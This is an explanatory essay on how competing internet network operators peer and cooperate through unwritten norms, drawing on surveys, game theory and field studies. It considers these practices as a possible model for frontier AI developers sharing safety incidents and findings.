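# Informal cooperation among rival network operators as a model for sharing AI safety information

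## How rival networks connect, and the question for AI developers

The internet consists of tens of thousands of independent networks, many of them run by companies that compete for the same customers. These companies still connect their networks, deliver each other's traffic and warn each other of attacks, mostly without a regulator's order or a written contract. The companies that build the most advanced AI models are also rivals, and each learns things about the dangers of its own models that would help the others be safer. The network operators' long practice of helping competitors is therefore a possible model for AI companies. Judging that model starts with understanding why a network needs its rivals.

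### Networks and routes

A network operator is an organisation that runs its own network on the internet and decides which other networks to connect to. Household internet providers are the most familiar kind, but mobile carriers, universities, streaming services and cloud companies also run networks. Engineers call each of these networks an autonomous system. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) gives the classic definition of an autonomous system as a set of routers, the machines that forward data, under a single technical administration. About 77,900 of these networks were active in January 2026, according to *BGP in 2025* (2026), an annual review from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. About 66,500 of them were at the edge of the internet and carried only their own traffic, while the other 11,400 also carried traffic for other networks.

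Data can reach a network only if other networks know a path to it, and they learn paths through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Suppose a university holds a block of internet addresses. Its router announces the block to the networks directly connected to it. Each neighbour compares the new path with any path it already has to those addresses and keeps the better one. If its choice has changed, it adds itself to the new path and announces it to its own neighbours. The announcement spreads across the world from network to network. When a link fails, routers send out a withdrawal, which spreads the same way. Each router that receives it switches to the best remaining path or, if it has none, withdraws the route in turn. Each network builds its own view of the internet from what its neighbours choose to pass on, and nobody has a complete map.

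BGP itself cannot check whether an announcement is true. A network that announces someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can attract traffic meant for those addresses. *Creating connectivity* (Meier-Hahn, 2015), a study based on interviews with network engineers, lists this among the main uncertainties of their work. Operators now have a partial check, because the holder of an address block can publish a record of which network may announce it. In mid-January 2026 about 60% of routes (611,866 of 1,026,777) matched such a record, according to NSRC's *IPv4 R&E Routing Table Report* (2026), and nearly all the others had no record. A matching record covers only the origin of a route, so operators still depend on the honesty and competence of the networks along the rest of the path.

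### Why nobody can sell the whole internet alone

Internet subscribers expect to reach everything online, but a provider with a million subscribers controls little beyond the lines that connect them. The sites they want are on other companies' networks, and traffic may cross several more networks on the way. Meier-Hahn calls this a paradox because operators compete in a market but have no product to sell unless they cooperate.

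Paying for access shifts this dependence to another network but doesn't remove it. A small provider can pay a larger one for access to the whole internet, but the larger one also has to get its routes from other networks. The chain ends with a few very large carriers, known as tier 1 networks, that buy access from nobody. According to BEREC (2024), the body of European telecoms regulators, they reach the entire internet through unpaid connections with other networks. So even the biggest carriers can sell full access only because their most direct competitors accept their traffic.

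### Two local providers and a third

Suppose two internet providers, Alder and Birch, compete for households in the same town, and their networks are not directly connected. Both pay a large carrier, Cedar, to carry their traffic to the rest of the internet, a service called *transit*. When an Alder subscriber makes a video call to a neighbour who uses Birch, the data travels to Cedar, which may be in a distant city, and back. *All About Peering* (Aguiar, 2025) compares this to a letter for a friend in your own town that is flown to a distribution centre across the country and back. Engineers call this detour tromboning. *Blurring Boundaries* (Weller, 2012) mentions traffic between users in one Latin American country that is exchanged in Miami, and local traffic in sub-Saharan Africa that is exchanged in Amsterdam.

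Alder and Birch both pay for the detour. Carriers usually charge for transit by capacity, at a monthly rate per megabit per second (Mbps). Suppose Cedar charges $0.25 per Mbps, close to the $0.26 for Singapore in TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing Trends in Asia*, and traffic between Alder and Birch peaks at 8,000 Mbps. Alder pays Cedar 8,000 × $0.25 = $2,000 a month for that traffic. Birch pays the same amount, so Cedar collects $4,000 a month for carrying the town's data out and back.

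The two rivals can bypass Cedar by *peering*, an arrangement in which two networks exchange traffic for each other's customers directly, usually without payment. They can do this at an *internet exchange*, a facility where many networks connect to one another and each member rents a port on the shared equipment. BEREC gives an average price of €611 a month, or about $700, for a 10,000 Mbps port at the major European exchanges. Alder and Birch each rent one, pay each other nothing, and save $1,300 a month apiece.

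The saving depends heavily on the price of transit. *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the lowest offers for a 10,000 Mbps transit port in the most competitive markets are $0.07 per Mbps. At that price Cedar would charge Alder only $560 for the traffic to Birch, less than the exchange port costs. Peering may still be worth it, since the same port connects Alder to every other exchange member willing to peer. The shorter path also reduces delay and keeps local calls working if the cable to Cedar is cut. Weller describes operators adjusting their mix of peering and transit as prices change, so that an extra unit of traffic costs them about the same either way.

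Peering gives Alder and Birch access only to each other's customers. Alder announces its own customers' addresses to Birch, but not the routes it learned from Cedar. If it announced those too, Birch could send traffic for any destination on the internet through Alder, and Alder would have to pay for it. Both networks therefore still buy transit to reach everyone else, but they need less of it.

Connections among many networks are hard to arrange because each pair needs its own connection session. *Survey of Characteristics of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements* (Woodcock and Adhikari, 2011) calculated that there were 10,296 pairs among the 144 networks that all peered with one another under a joint agreement at the Hong Kong exchange. A *route server* reduces the work. Each member announces its routes once to this machine, typically run by the exchange, which forwards them to the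 others. The data itself still passes directly between members, according to the technical specification, *Internet Exchange BGP Route Server* (Jasinska, Hilliard and colleagues, 2016). Engineers who peer this way never have to meet, but some of those Meier-Hahn interviewed refuse to do it because they distrust having a third party between themselves and their peers.

In practice, large networks often skip the exchange's shared equipment and run a private cable between their machines in a data centre. Kreitem (2026), in *The Peering Disconnect*, warns that some big content companies are moving towards direct links with selected partners, which leaves smaller providers to buy transit or connect at distant exchanges. Most peering in BEREC's European data is unpaid, but paid peering made up around 46% of incoming peering traffic at the four largest French providers in 2022.

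### Norms, contracts, standards and laws

Cedar bills under a contract, but much of what happens between Alder and Birch rests on an *informal norm*, a group's shared expectation about how its members should behave. No authority has enacted the norm, and members uphold it through their own reactions, such as approving, complaining, or no longer dealing with the offender.

An operator can announce a large block of addresses as a single route, or split it into hundreds of smaller ones to steer traffic more finely. Each extra route takes up memory in routers worldwide, whose owners get nothing in return. BGP sets no limit on the number of routes, so the system depends on what APNIC calls "enlightened self-interest". This restrains operators only partly. Of roughly 1,050,000 routes in January 2026, about 544,000 were smaller pieces of blocks that already had a route of their own. But operators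 do consolidate their routes. On 1 November 2025 the US Department of Agriculture's network withdrew 3,122 of these smaller routes, and the next day it was announcing 23, which covered more addresses than the withdrawn ones had.

Unlike a norm, a contract binds particular parties to terms they accepted, and a court can enforce it. The distinction is less clear in peering. More than 99% of the peering agreements in Woodcock and Adhikari's survey had no written document, yet operators could still name a country whose law governed the agreement, so an unwritten agreement may well count as a contract. The norm supplies its content. Two engineers can agree to peer in a short conversation because both already know what peering involves.

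Technical standards are written down, often in great detail. The specifications for BGP and for route servers come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes standards after public review and consensus among its participants. They define the format of messages and how routers should handle them. A router that departs from them may fail to work with its neighbours. But no specification covers whether Alder should peer with Birch, or whether Alder's engineers should answer the phone when Birch calls at three in the morning about an Alder customer flooding it with junk traffic.

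French law requires operators of public networks to grant requests from other public operators to connect. They must justify any refusal, and the regulator can settle the dispute. Such duties are unusual. OECD's *Internet Traffic Exchange* describes a market built on voluntary agreements, "largely without regulation or central organisation". One of Meier-Hahn's interviewees said that little stops one network from wronging another "other than community backlash".

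### The question for AI developers

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but in testing and running their models they also find safety information that their rivals could use. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, including during testing. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone defeat a model's safeguards or compromise its security. A *dangerous-capability finding* is evidence that a model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a weapon.

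If a company keeps such knowledge to itself, a competitor may discover the same problem only after it has caused harm, some of it to the public. Several frontier developers already exchange some of this knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But a developer can train and sell a model without a rival's help, whereas Alder cannot offer its subscribers the internet on its own. Could unwritten norms like the operators', upheld by the competitors themselves, still lead AI developers to share incidents, vulnerabilities and dangerous-capability findings with one another?

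## Peering agreements made without a written contract

More than 99% of peering agreements have no written document, according to surveys of operators in 2011, 2016 and 2021 by Packet Clearing House, a non-profit organisation that supports internet exchanges. The figure is sound as a count of agreements, but most of those agreements involve little traffic, and operators say the largest networks usually sign contracts with each other.

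### The Packet Clearing House surveys

For the 2011 survey, Woodcock and Adhikari asked for volunteers on the mailing lists of operators' groups around the world. Respondents listed the networks they peered with and stated, for each one, whether a written agreement existed, whether both sides had the same terms, and which country's law applied. In *2016 Survey of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements*, Woodcock and Frigino (2016) repeated these questions and also interviewed 35 of the responding networks. The largest earlier survey had covered sixteen agreements, all in the United States, according to the slides they used to present their results.

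| | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements analysed | 142,210 | 1,935,822 |
| Networks represented | 4,331 | 10,794 |
| Countries | 96 | 148 |
| Share of the world's carriers | 86% | 60% |
| Agreements with a written contract | 698 (0.49%) | 1,347 (0.07%) |
| Handshake agreements | 99.51% | 99.93% |
| Agreements with the same terms for both sides | 99.73% | 99.98% |

In 2016 both parties to an agreement reported on it in 477,755 cases, and their answers matched in 98.71% of them. It's harder to tell how well the volunteers represented everyone else. Woodcock and Adhikari acknowledged that they had no independent record of the world's peering agreements to compare with their sample.

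Several of the operators interviewed in 2016 expected written contracts to become even rarer. Contracts were expiring, or the companies that had signed them had merged into others, and nobody was renewing the contracts even though the networks kept exchanging more traffic.

### Terms that both sides take as understood

Woodcock and Frigino describe a common understanding in which each side of a handshake agreement announces only the routes to its own customers, as Alder and Birch do, and takes reasonable care to help prevent abusive or criminal misuse of the network. Neither side normally has to meet any other requirement.

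The rule about customer routes is precise, and Birch can see from Alder's announcements whether Alder follows it. The duty of care is much less precise. If a machine on Alder's network attacks a Birch customer, Birch can expect Alder to help stop it, but the understanding sets no deadline and does not define reasonable help. Operators rely on one another's goodwill for prompt and adequate help.

Two peering networks almost always put their agreement under the law of one of their own countries, and they choose some countries' law much more often than others'. When a Russian network agreed to peer with a network outside Russia, Ukraine and Romania, the two always chose the law of the partner's country.

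The people who make these agreements are called peering coordinators. They often meet at peering forums, which operators organise themselves many times a year. They also find each other through PeeringDB, a free database in which networks list where they connect and whom to contact. Some operators refuse to peer with a network that has no entry there, according to the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access.

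### How the count reaches 99.9%

Much of the 2016 total comes from joint agreements at internet exchanges, like the one in Hong Kong, because PCH counts each pair of members as a separate agreement. The largest joint agreement, at the Matrix exchange in Jakarta, had 1,021 participants. Woodcock and Frigino put the number of connections among them at about 1.04 million (1,021 × 1,021), counting each pair from both sides. That is more than half of the 1.94 million agreements in the survey, which also counted an agreement twice if both parties reported it. The survey may not have captured every connection in Jakarta, but a few such exchanges can make up most of the total.

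Joint agreements also explain most of the apparent decline in written contracts, whose share of all agreements fell sevenfold between the two surveys. The number of written contracts in the data almost doubled, from 698 to 1,347, and the number per network represented fell only from about 0.16 to 0.12. The share fell mainly because handshake agreements rose from about 33 per network to 179.

PCH's definition of a written agreement is also narrow, and even people filling in the survey form were unsure what counted. During the 2021 round, an operator asked how to classify route-server peers, since he had a contract with the exchange that ran the server but none with the other members. Woodcock (2021), in *PCH Peering Survey 2021*, answered that only a contract between the two peering networks counted. A network can therefore sign an agreement with an exchange, peer with hundreds of members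 through it, and report no written agreements. In the same discussion, Thompson (2021), a consultant, asked about a contract that covers the link between two networks but does not mention peering.

### Agreements and traffic

The main objection to PCH's figure is that it gives every agreement the same weight. Suppose Alder peers with 999 networks through a route server and has one private link, under a written contract, to a large video service. By PCH's method, 99.9% of Alder's peering agreements are unwritten. But if the video link carries 70% of Alder's peering traffic, most of that traffic is under contract.

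Operators argued about this in July 2014 on the mailing list of NANOG, the North American Network Operators' Group. Miles Fidelman pointed out that Netflix reportedly accounted for about a third of internet traffic and that Verizon was huge. Woodcock (2014) replied that the connection between the two companies, if it was in the data at all, would be one agreement in 142,210. He wrote that the survey was "of interconnection norms, not of hugeness". Fidelman (2014) then asked how the results would look by amount of traffic, and whether carriers with a monopoly behaved differently from those with competitors.

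Nobody has been able to measure how much traffic travels under handshake agreements. Woodcock explained that operators would have to hand over detailed traffic records, which they guard much more closely than lists of peers, and that PCH had been trying for twenty years to find a way to measure it. The amount is also hard to define. A participant in a later NANOG discussion pointed out that most data crosses at least three networks, so the same data may travel partly under a contract and partly under a handshake. Gilmore (2016) thought that traffic that small networks send over transit eventually reaches a contracted peering link, because "the people in the core contract their sessions", but he doubted that this mattered to the small networks.

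Operators' own estimates of how much peering is informal differ, and none of those cited here came with data. Bush (2014), a veteran network engineer, wrote that small operators do the vast majority of peering informally but exchange only a small fraction of the traffic, while "the big kids peer very formally". His small research network peered informally with his employer, and he suspected that the employer had no other informal peering. Livingood (2016), an executive at the US cable company Comcast, asked about the share by traffic volume and suggested 50%, a number he said he had made up. Phil Bedard (2016) answered that large content companies and consumer internet providers have written agreements even when neither pays, so the share of traffic under handshake agreements could not be near 99%. Bakker (2016), in *PCH Peering Paper*, thought it was still much closer to 99% than to 50%.

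Paid peering can make up a much smaller share of agreements than of traffic. In the 2016 survey, only 0.02% of agreements had different terms for the two sides, a category that includes paid peering. In BEREC's French data, paid peering accounted for nearly half of incoming peering traffic. The figures come from different years and the second covers only France, but a gap this wide is hard to explain unless paid agreements carry far more traffic on average than the rest.

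### Refused requests and PCH's purpose

Herrin (2014), who ran a small network consultancy, called the survey the most thorough he had seen, but noted that it covered only successful requests. If a large carrier turns down a small network, or the small network never asks because it expects a refusal, there is no agreement to report. The survey therefore provides little evidence of what happens when one side is strong enough to dictate terms.

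In Woodcock and Frigino's data, carriers that announce more addresses generally have more peering partners, but a cluster of very large carriers have far fewer than their size would predict. Woodcock and Frigino argue that these carriers restrict peering on purpose, because they control the only route to their subscribers and can charge other networks for a good connection. Whether or not this is always the motive, informal peering on equal terms is much less available from these carriers than the overall percentages suggest.

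In its invitation to the 2021 round, which Thompson quotes in full, PCH credited the earlier surveys with giving regulators a "data-driven basis for refraining from prescriptively regulating" how networks connect. It warned operators that if they didn't take part, their way of doing business would seem less normal to policymakers. That gave operators who liked the informal system a reason to respond. Operators with written contracts may have found it harder to take part, since such contracts often contain confidentiality clauses, though PCH offered to work around these. Neither bias could plausibly turn a minority of handshake agreements into 99%, but both make the exact decimals less trustworthy.

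### Contracts between large networks

In *Interconnection agreements at scale*, Hannigan and Snijders (2017) call it "a myth" that all peering rests on a handshake. Writing as practitioners, they say most internet traffic travels over private links between two networks. Some of these links rest on a handshake or an email, others on a short non-binding memorandum, and others on a long contract negotiated by lawyers.

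Their list of common contract terms starts from the same customs as a handshake. Each network announces its customers' routes, pays its own costs and promises not to abuse the connection. The contract then adds duties that the two sides can measure:

- Each network staffs an operations centre around the clock and fixes reported problems within a reasonable time.
- Each filters the routes it receives from its customers, so that it doesn't pass on false ones.
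- The two move their traffic from an exchange to a private link once it has averaged 15% or more of capacity for about three months.
- They enlarge the private link when traffic regularly reaches 65% of its capacity.

The numbers are negotiable, and the contract usually also includes a confidentiality clause, a fixed term and a choice of court.

Hannigan and Snijders advise operators to decide whether to sign a contract by considering what they would lose if the connection ended. Peering at an exchange "is usually done by a handshake and should remain that way", because lawyers would cost more than the connection is worth. A contract makes sense when losing the link would sharply raise costs or slow down the service. In their example, a network that has to replace a link carrying 500,000 Mbps with transit at $2.00 per Mbps pays $1 million a month. At the lowest 2026 transit price of $0.07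 per Mbps, it would pay about $35,000 a month, which weakens the cost argument for a contract. However, the network would still have to find another way to carry all that traffic at short notice.

Some recent deals between large companies are much more formal than a handshake agreement. Deutsche Telekom and Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites, agreed in September 2026 to connect their networks directly after years of disagreement over who should pay. *Peering* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the direct links are part of a partnership in which a Telekom subsidiary will sell Cloudflare's security services to businesses. In November, Antipov (2026) reported for the Russian news site SecurityLab that Vodafone's German network was moving to charging partner networks according to traffic.

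### How long an agreement takes

Reaching a peering agreement often takes weeks or months, even if most peering needs only a short conversation. For *A Survey on the Current Internet Interconnection Practices* (2020), Marcos, Chiesa and colleagues asked 106 operators between December 2017 and January 2018 how long the process takes. Most found a suitable partner within hours or days. Discussing terms typically took days or weeks, and the legal stage tended to be the slowest. The whole process usually took months for 34.9% of the operators, weeks for 28.3% and days for only 6.6%. Only 11.3% answered that legal procedures did not apply to them.

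This result can be consistent with PCH's surveys because the two measured different things. Marcos and colleagues asked only about agreements between two networks, which leaves out the joint agreements that make up most of PCH's count. Their questions also covered transit, which operators buy under contract. And they counted operators, whereas PCH counted agreements. An operator with 500 handshake agreements and two contracts would report 99.6% handshakes to PCH, and could truthfully tell Marcos and colleagues that its agreements involve lawyers. The other 88.7% did not necessarily all need lawyers, since respondents could also answer that the question was unclear or that the information was confidential.

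The operators were less concerned about revealing whom they connected with than about revealing the terms. When asked how sensitive each kind of information was, 56% gave prices one of the two highest scores out of five, and about a third did the same for the length of an agreement. Outsiders can often work out from public routing data which networks are connected, but they can't see the price.

### Where peering is informal

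Peering is informal mainly at the public exchanges and among small and medium-sized networks. An operator there may have hundreds of partners, and if one disconnects, the traffic can go over transit at little extra cost. Peering is mostly formal on the large private links between major carriers, content companies and consumer internet providers, where a single partner can matter a great deal. Those links probably carry most of the traffic, although the evidence is testimony from experienced operators rather than measurement.

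The balance may still be shifting. APNIC's *Reflections on a transforming interconnection ecosystem* (2026) mentions a widespread belief that traffic is moving away from the exchanges. Luciani and Souter reply in *Peering market at a glance* (2026) that the peering market is changing rather than declining. If the big content companies move to direct links with selected partners, as Kreitem warns, written contracts will probably cover more traffic even as the number of handshake agreements keeps growing.

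Frontier AI developers, like major networks, are few and large, so in that respect the contracts between major networks are a closer precedent for them than handshake agreements at an exchange. But even those contracts leave a lot to custom. Hannigan and Snijders value them partly as a signal that both sides will cooperate on matters the text does not cover. A promise to fix problems "within a reasonable timeframe" also depends on what engineers at both companies consider reasonable.

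## Why informal agreements between rivals hold

A network that breaks a peering agreement faces little legal risk. Neither side usually pays for the connection, so there is little money to sue for, and one engineer whom Meier-Hahn interviewed called even written peering contracts "quasi unenforceable". Yet most operators keep their agreements with competitors most of the time. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, describes precisely when keeping an agreement is in an operator's interest.

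### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose infected computers on Alder's network regularly attack Birch's customers, and infected computers on Birch's network regularly attack Alder's. Each month, each company either helps by tracing and stopping the attacks, or refuses and saves the staff time. The numbers below represent how well each company does that month.

| | Birch helps | Birch refuses |
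|---|---|---|
| Alder helps | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 0, Birch 5 |
| Alder refuses | Alder 5, Birch 0 | Alder 1, Birch 1 |

If Birch helps, Alder gets 5 by refusing and only 3 by helping. If Birch refuses, Alder gets 1 by refusing and 0 by helping. Alder therefore does better by refusing, whatever Birch does, and Birch is in the same position. If they deal with each other only once, both refuse and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had helped. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma and write T for the payoff from refusing a partner who helps (here 5), R for the payoff when both help (3) and P for the payoff when both refuse (1).

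The calculation changes if the two companies meet every month. Suppose each one helps until it catches the other refusing, and from then on refuses for good. Let q be the probability that Birch notices when Alder refuses. It may be well below 1, because attacks can continue even when Alder does its best. Let d be the weight Alder gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. It is 0 if Alder doesn't care about next month at all, and close to 1 if Alder cares about it almost as much as about today. Alder can then work out whether refusing is worthwhile:

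1. By refusing, Alder gains T − R this month.
2. If Birch notices, Alder gets P instead of R in every later month, and so loses R − P each time.
3. Next month's loss counts as d(R − P), the following month's as d²(R − P), and so on. These add up to d(R − P)/(1 − d).
4. Birch notices only with probability q, so the expected loss is q·d·(R − P)/(1 − d).

Alder keeps cooperating if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

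T − R ≤ q·d·(R − P)/(1 − d)

The same condition applies if Alder plans to refuse every month until Birch catches it, because Alder faces the same comparison again each month.

With the payoffs in the table, T − R and R − P are both 2. If Birch always notices a refusal (q = 1), the condition is 2 ≤ 2d/(1 − d), which holds when d is at least 0.5. If Birch notices only one refusal in four (q = 0.25), the condition becomes 2 ≤ 0.5d/(1 − d), and d must be at least 0.8. Alder therefore has to care much more about the future to keep cooperating when Birch will probably miss a refusal.

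Now suppose that one month Alder has an unusual opportunity, such as using something Birch told it in confidence to win over Birch's largest customer. Alder's payoff from cheating would be 20 instead of 5. Even if Birch is certain to notice, 17 ≤ 2d/(1 − d) holds only when d is at least 17/19, or about 0.89. A company that has kept many small promises may therefore still break one when it has much more to gain.

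### The end of the relationship, gossip and mistakes

Impatience alone rarely pushes a business's d this low. A company that discounts future money at 1% a month has a d of about 0.99. But d also includes the chance that the relationship will continue. If Alder thinks Birch has a 50% chance of closing down each month, d falls to 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.495, and cooperation fails even when Birch notices everything. A known end date is worse still. In the final month, neither company has anything to lose by refusing, so both refuse. That leaves them with nothing to lose in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

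Alder may also lose more than Birch's help if it cheats. If ten networks help Alder, and all of them stop when they hear that it cheated Birch, Alder loses 20 a month instead of 2. The d needed to resist the prize of 20 then falls from 0.89 to 17/37, or about 0.46. Gossip can therefore sustain an agreement that two companies could not sustain alone.

If Birch permanently stops helping whenever Alder appears to cheat, an honest mistake can end cooperation. With a 2% chance each month that an honest failure looks like cheating, cooperation lasts 50 months on average before a misunderstanding ends it. Birch could instead stop helping for two months and then start again. If Birch always notices cheating, Alder's loss is 2d + 2d², which outweighs a gain of 2 when d is at least 0.62. Companies that expect a long relationship can therefore resume cooperation after a pause and still deter cheating.

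Even when the condition holds, cooperation may never start. If Alder expects Birch to refuse every month, Alder does best to refuse too, however much both care about the future. Rivals also need a reason to expect cooperation from each other, and a norm that both already know can provide one.

### Ranchers, diamond dealers and shared pastures

Several researchers have studied groups that keep order among themselves with little help from the courts. For *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) interviewed 73 people about stray cattle in Shasta County, a rural area of northern California. In most of the county, the law did not make cattle owners pay for accidental damage on unfenced land, but in a few districts it did. The ranchers ignored the difference, and nearly all of them believed that owners should be responsible for their animals everywhere. Local lawyers and insurance adjusters knew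 almost nothing about which rule applied where. Ellickson argues that learning and enforcing the law took more trouble than the neighbours' own ways of dealing with each other.

The neighbours expected to deal with each other for years over water supplies, fence repairs, controlled burns and the volunteer fire department. They put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. A rancher who found a neighbour's animal in his herd might feed it for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and ask for nothing. When the cattle of a man Ellickson calls Frank Ellis ate $300 to $500 worth of Larry Brennan's hay, Ellis offered hay from his own barn. Brennan turned it down, partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

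Ranchers who felt wronged began with gossip. If that failed, they might threaten to shoot the animals or herd them somewhere very inconvenient for the owner. Complaints to the county, demands for money and lawsuits were more serious steps. Gossip worked on families who had lived in the county for generations and planned to stay, but not on Ellis, who had lived there for about ten years and cared little what his neighbours or the other cattlemen thought of him. The quarrel over his cattle reached a hearing before the county's elected board.

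Ellickson acknowledged that cooperative people were probably overrepresented among the 28 landowners he interviewed. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of his later book on the county, also points to passages where he accepts that the law affects informal order. Most of the quarrels were over a little grass, and these low stakes are a bigger limit on the comparison with technology companies.

Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Two dealers can make a binding sale with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche*, "luck and blessing". To join, applicants need at least two years in the trade, and the club displays their photographs for ten days so that members can object. New members then spend two years on probation. A dealer from out of town can trade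 there only if a member agrees to cover any debts the visitor leaves behind.

Members must take their disputes to the club's arbitrators, and the club fines or expels anyone who goes to court instead. The arbitrators keep a judgment secret as long as the loser pays promptly, so a dealer who pays late risks his reputation as well. The club also belongs to a federation of twenty such exchanges around the world. They enforce each other's judgments as far as local law allows, so a dealer can't easily escape a judgment by moving abroad.

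These handshakes are less informal than they look, because the dealers have a written rulebook and courts respect their promise to use arbitration. Bernstein also noticed that younger dealers, who knew their trading partners less well, often wrote down the main terms. She concluded that an industry's own norms prevail over the law only while members find it in their interest to follow them.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for common features in long-lasting arrangements for sharing pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight:

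- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors check how people behave, and they are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties are graduated: a first or minor offence brings a light penalty, and serious or repeated offences bring heavier ones.
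- Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets them organise themselves.
- Large systems consist of small groups nested within bigger ones.

In some Japanese villages, for example, guards who caught a neighbour breaking the rules of the common land could demand money and sake on the spot. A light penalty shows the offender that others are watching, and it doesn't drive away someone who made a mistake or had a bad year. Such a penalty works like Birch's two-month suspension, if people usually notice offences and expect to keep living together.

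The ranchers managed without appointed monitors or judges, probably because they seldom lost much from a single breach. Villagers who depended on the common land for their living, and dealers who could lose a valuable stone, appointed their own monitors or judges.

### What operators say about trust

Meier-Hahn interviewed 50 network engineers, peering coordinators and exchange staff between August 2014 and February 2015, and analysed 38 of the interviews to learn what part trust played in their work. Thirty-six of the 38 people said trust mattered, and the other two denied it. The findings were preliminary and weighted towards Europe and the United States. Meier-Hahn also met some of the interviewees at industry conferences, where people who value personal contact are easiest to find.

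For many network engineers, trust was personal. One had flown to Australia just to meet a few people before peering with them. Trusted colleagues expect to reach each other at any hour, and will bypass procedure to get a competitor's line working again. An engineer can tell a trusted rival about an embarrassing fault without first signing a confidentiality agreement. According to Meier-Hahn in APNIC's *The Internet was built on trust* (2017), this is possible because engineers understand that they must not abuse what they learn about another network while helping to repair it. The economist Eric von Hippel found engineers at rival steel companies trading know-how on a similar basis.

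Many engineers trace these habits to the years before the internet became commercial in the 1990s, when they had to cooperate to show that it could work at all. This history gave later operators a reason to expect help from competitors. The community is also small enough for reputations to spread. Meier-Hahn estimated that at most 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 networks at the time actively managed their own connections, and compared the people doing this work to the population of a small town. But interviewees from Russia, Africa and Latin America tended to see themselves as outsiders to this community.

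Other operators trusted their peers because they saw no reason for those peers to cheat. One gave the example of the rule that an operator announces only its customers' routes to a peer. An operator that breaks this rule loses money. "My self-interest polices that trust," he said. Here the payoff for cheating (T) is lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), so there is no dilemma. Operators' good record of keeping this rule is therefore weak evidence that they would keep one that was profitable to break.

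Operators rely on distrust as well as trust, sometimes towards the same person. They limit how many routes they will accept from a peer, check those routes against a registry's database and watch for unusual traffic. "You can trust your own wife, not the peering partner," one operator said. They also pool measuring equipment through projects such as RIPE Atlas, so that each can see how its network looks from outside. These practices raise q, the chance that an operator notices cheating, which lets it cooperate with people it only partly trusts.

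Operators may not cooperate at all when they can't check whether the other side is keeping its promise. For example, two networks could agree to prioritize each other's urgent traffic, but interviewees said that such promises fail because nobody could easily monitor them and no contract would enforce them.

Competition can also prevent an agreement that would save both sides money. A provider may turn down a peering request because it fears that the other network will expand into its region. Several established providers told one global carrier in writing that they wanted to charge it for peering because it competed with them too strongly. The payoffs in the table don't include this rivalry. If Alder counts Birch's gain as partly its own loss, helping is worth less than 3 to Alder, and a smaller temptation is enough to end the cooperation.

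Operators forgive mistakes more readily than lies. They expect an engineer who has caused trouble for others to explain and apologise. Two interviewees had peers who ended a connection and then pretended it was a technical fault. One interviewee said he had since avoided both the person and the company, more because of the lie than the disconnection.

A false route can bring a much faster reaction. *The New Cartographers* (Mathew and Cheshire, 2010) describes how, in February 2008, the Pakistan Internet Exchange tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread abroad through PCCW, a carrier in Hong Kong, and for about two hours networks around the world sent traffic meant for YouTube to Pakistan. PCCW disconnected the exchange until the other networks had recovered. One of Meier-Hahn's interviewees said that the rest of the internet comes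 down on anyone who lies about routes "like a ton of bricks". Another said that in theory a network that breaks the rules gets its wires cut, but in practice it was "not quite so obvious". Meier-Hahn wrote in 2017 that nobody yet knew how common such punishments were.

Asking for a contract can damage trust. When one engineer tried to put a long-standing handshake agreement in writing, the other side accused him of breaking trust. Operators whose trust was based on calculation also preferred handshake agreements, because they saw peering as a deal between equals that either could do without. They had less reason to worry about whether a partner would keep its promises if they could walk away.

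### Whether personal trust needs organisations behind it

*The Social Construction of Internet Routing* recounts the three years Ashwin Mathew spent studying the people who keep internet routing working in North America and South Asia. Mathew agrees with Meier-Hahn that personal trust is essential, but argues that it isn't enough without central organisations.

*The myth of the decentralised internet* (Mathew, 2016) supports this with the history of NSFNET, the publicly funded American network that came before the commercial internet. Engineers who had worked on it recalled that "everybody trusted everybody". But NSFNET's operators kept a central database of routes and blocked any announcement that did not match it. When private companies took over in 1995, participation in the replacement database was voluntary. Many providers stayed out because their entries would have shown competitors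 who their customers were. The database became incomplete and unreliable, and operators found it much harder to keep false routes from spreading.

The engineers still relied on trust among themselves after 1995, but the information had become commercially valuable and nobody could insist that companies provide it. Every network stood to gain from a complete database, so this is a discouraging precedent for voluntary sharing between competitors.

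Mathew found a similar mixture of personal ties and organisations among people who work in information security. In EDUCAUSE Review's *How Can We Trust?*, Mathew reports a survey in which they rated colleagues and trusted peers at other organisations above formal information-sharing bodies as sources of news about attacks, though they considered those bodies important too. Mathew's *Cooperation and Learning in Information Security* quotes a member of one closed trust group who expected it to expel anyone who leaked, and possibly the person who had recommended the leaker. The summary of the full study, in *Trust, Cooperation, and Learning in Information Security*, concludes that institutions can provide a foundation for personal trust, but that neither can replace the other.

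Meier-Hahn doubts that trust needs this backing to work worldwide, and draws on a study of currency traders by the sociologists Karin Knorr Cetina and Urs Bruegger. The traders formed what the two called a global microstructure. They all watched the same market on their screens and reacted to one another across time zones, without a large organisation to coordinate them. Network engineers watch the internet in a similar way. When Meier-Hahn checked the chat channels they use, more than 400 people were present in each, and engineers in one part of the world signed on as others signed off. She warns that if governments or companies made these arrangements more formal, they could weaken the personal ties that the arrangements depend on.

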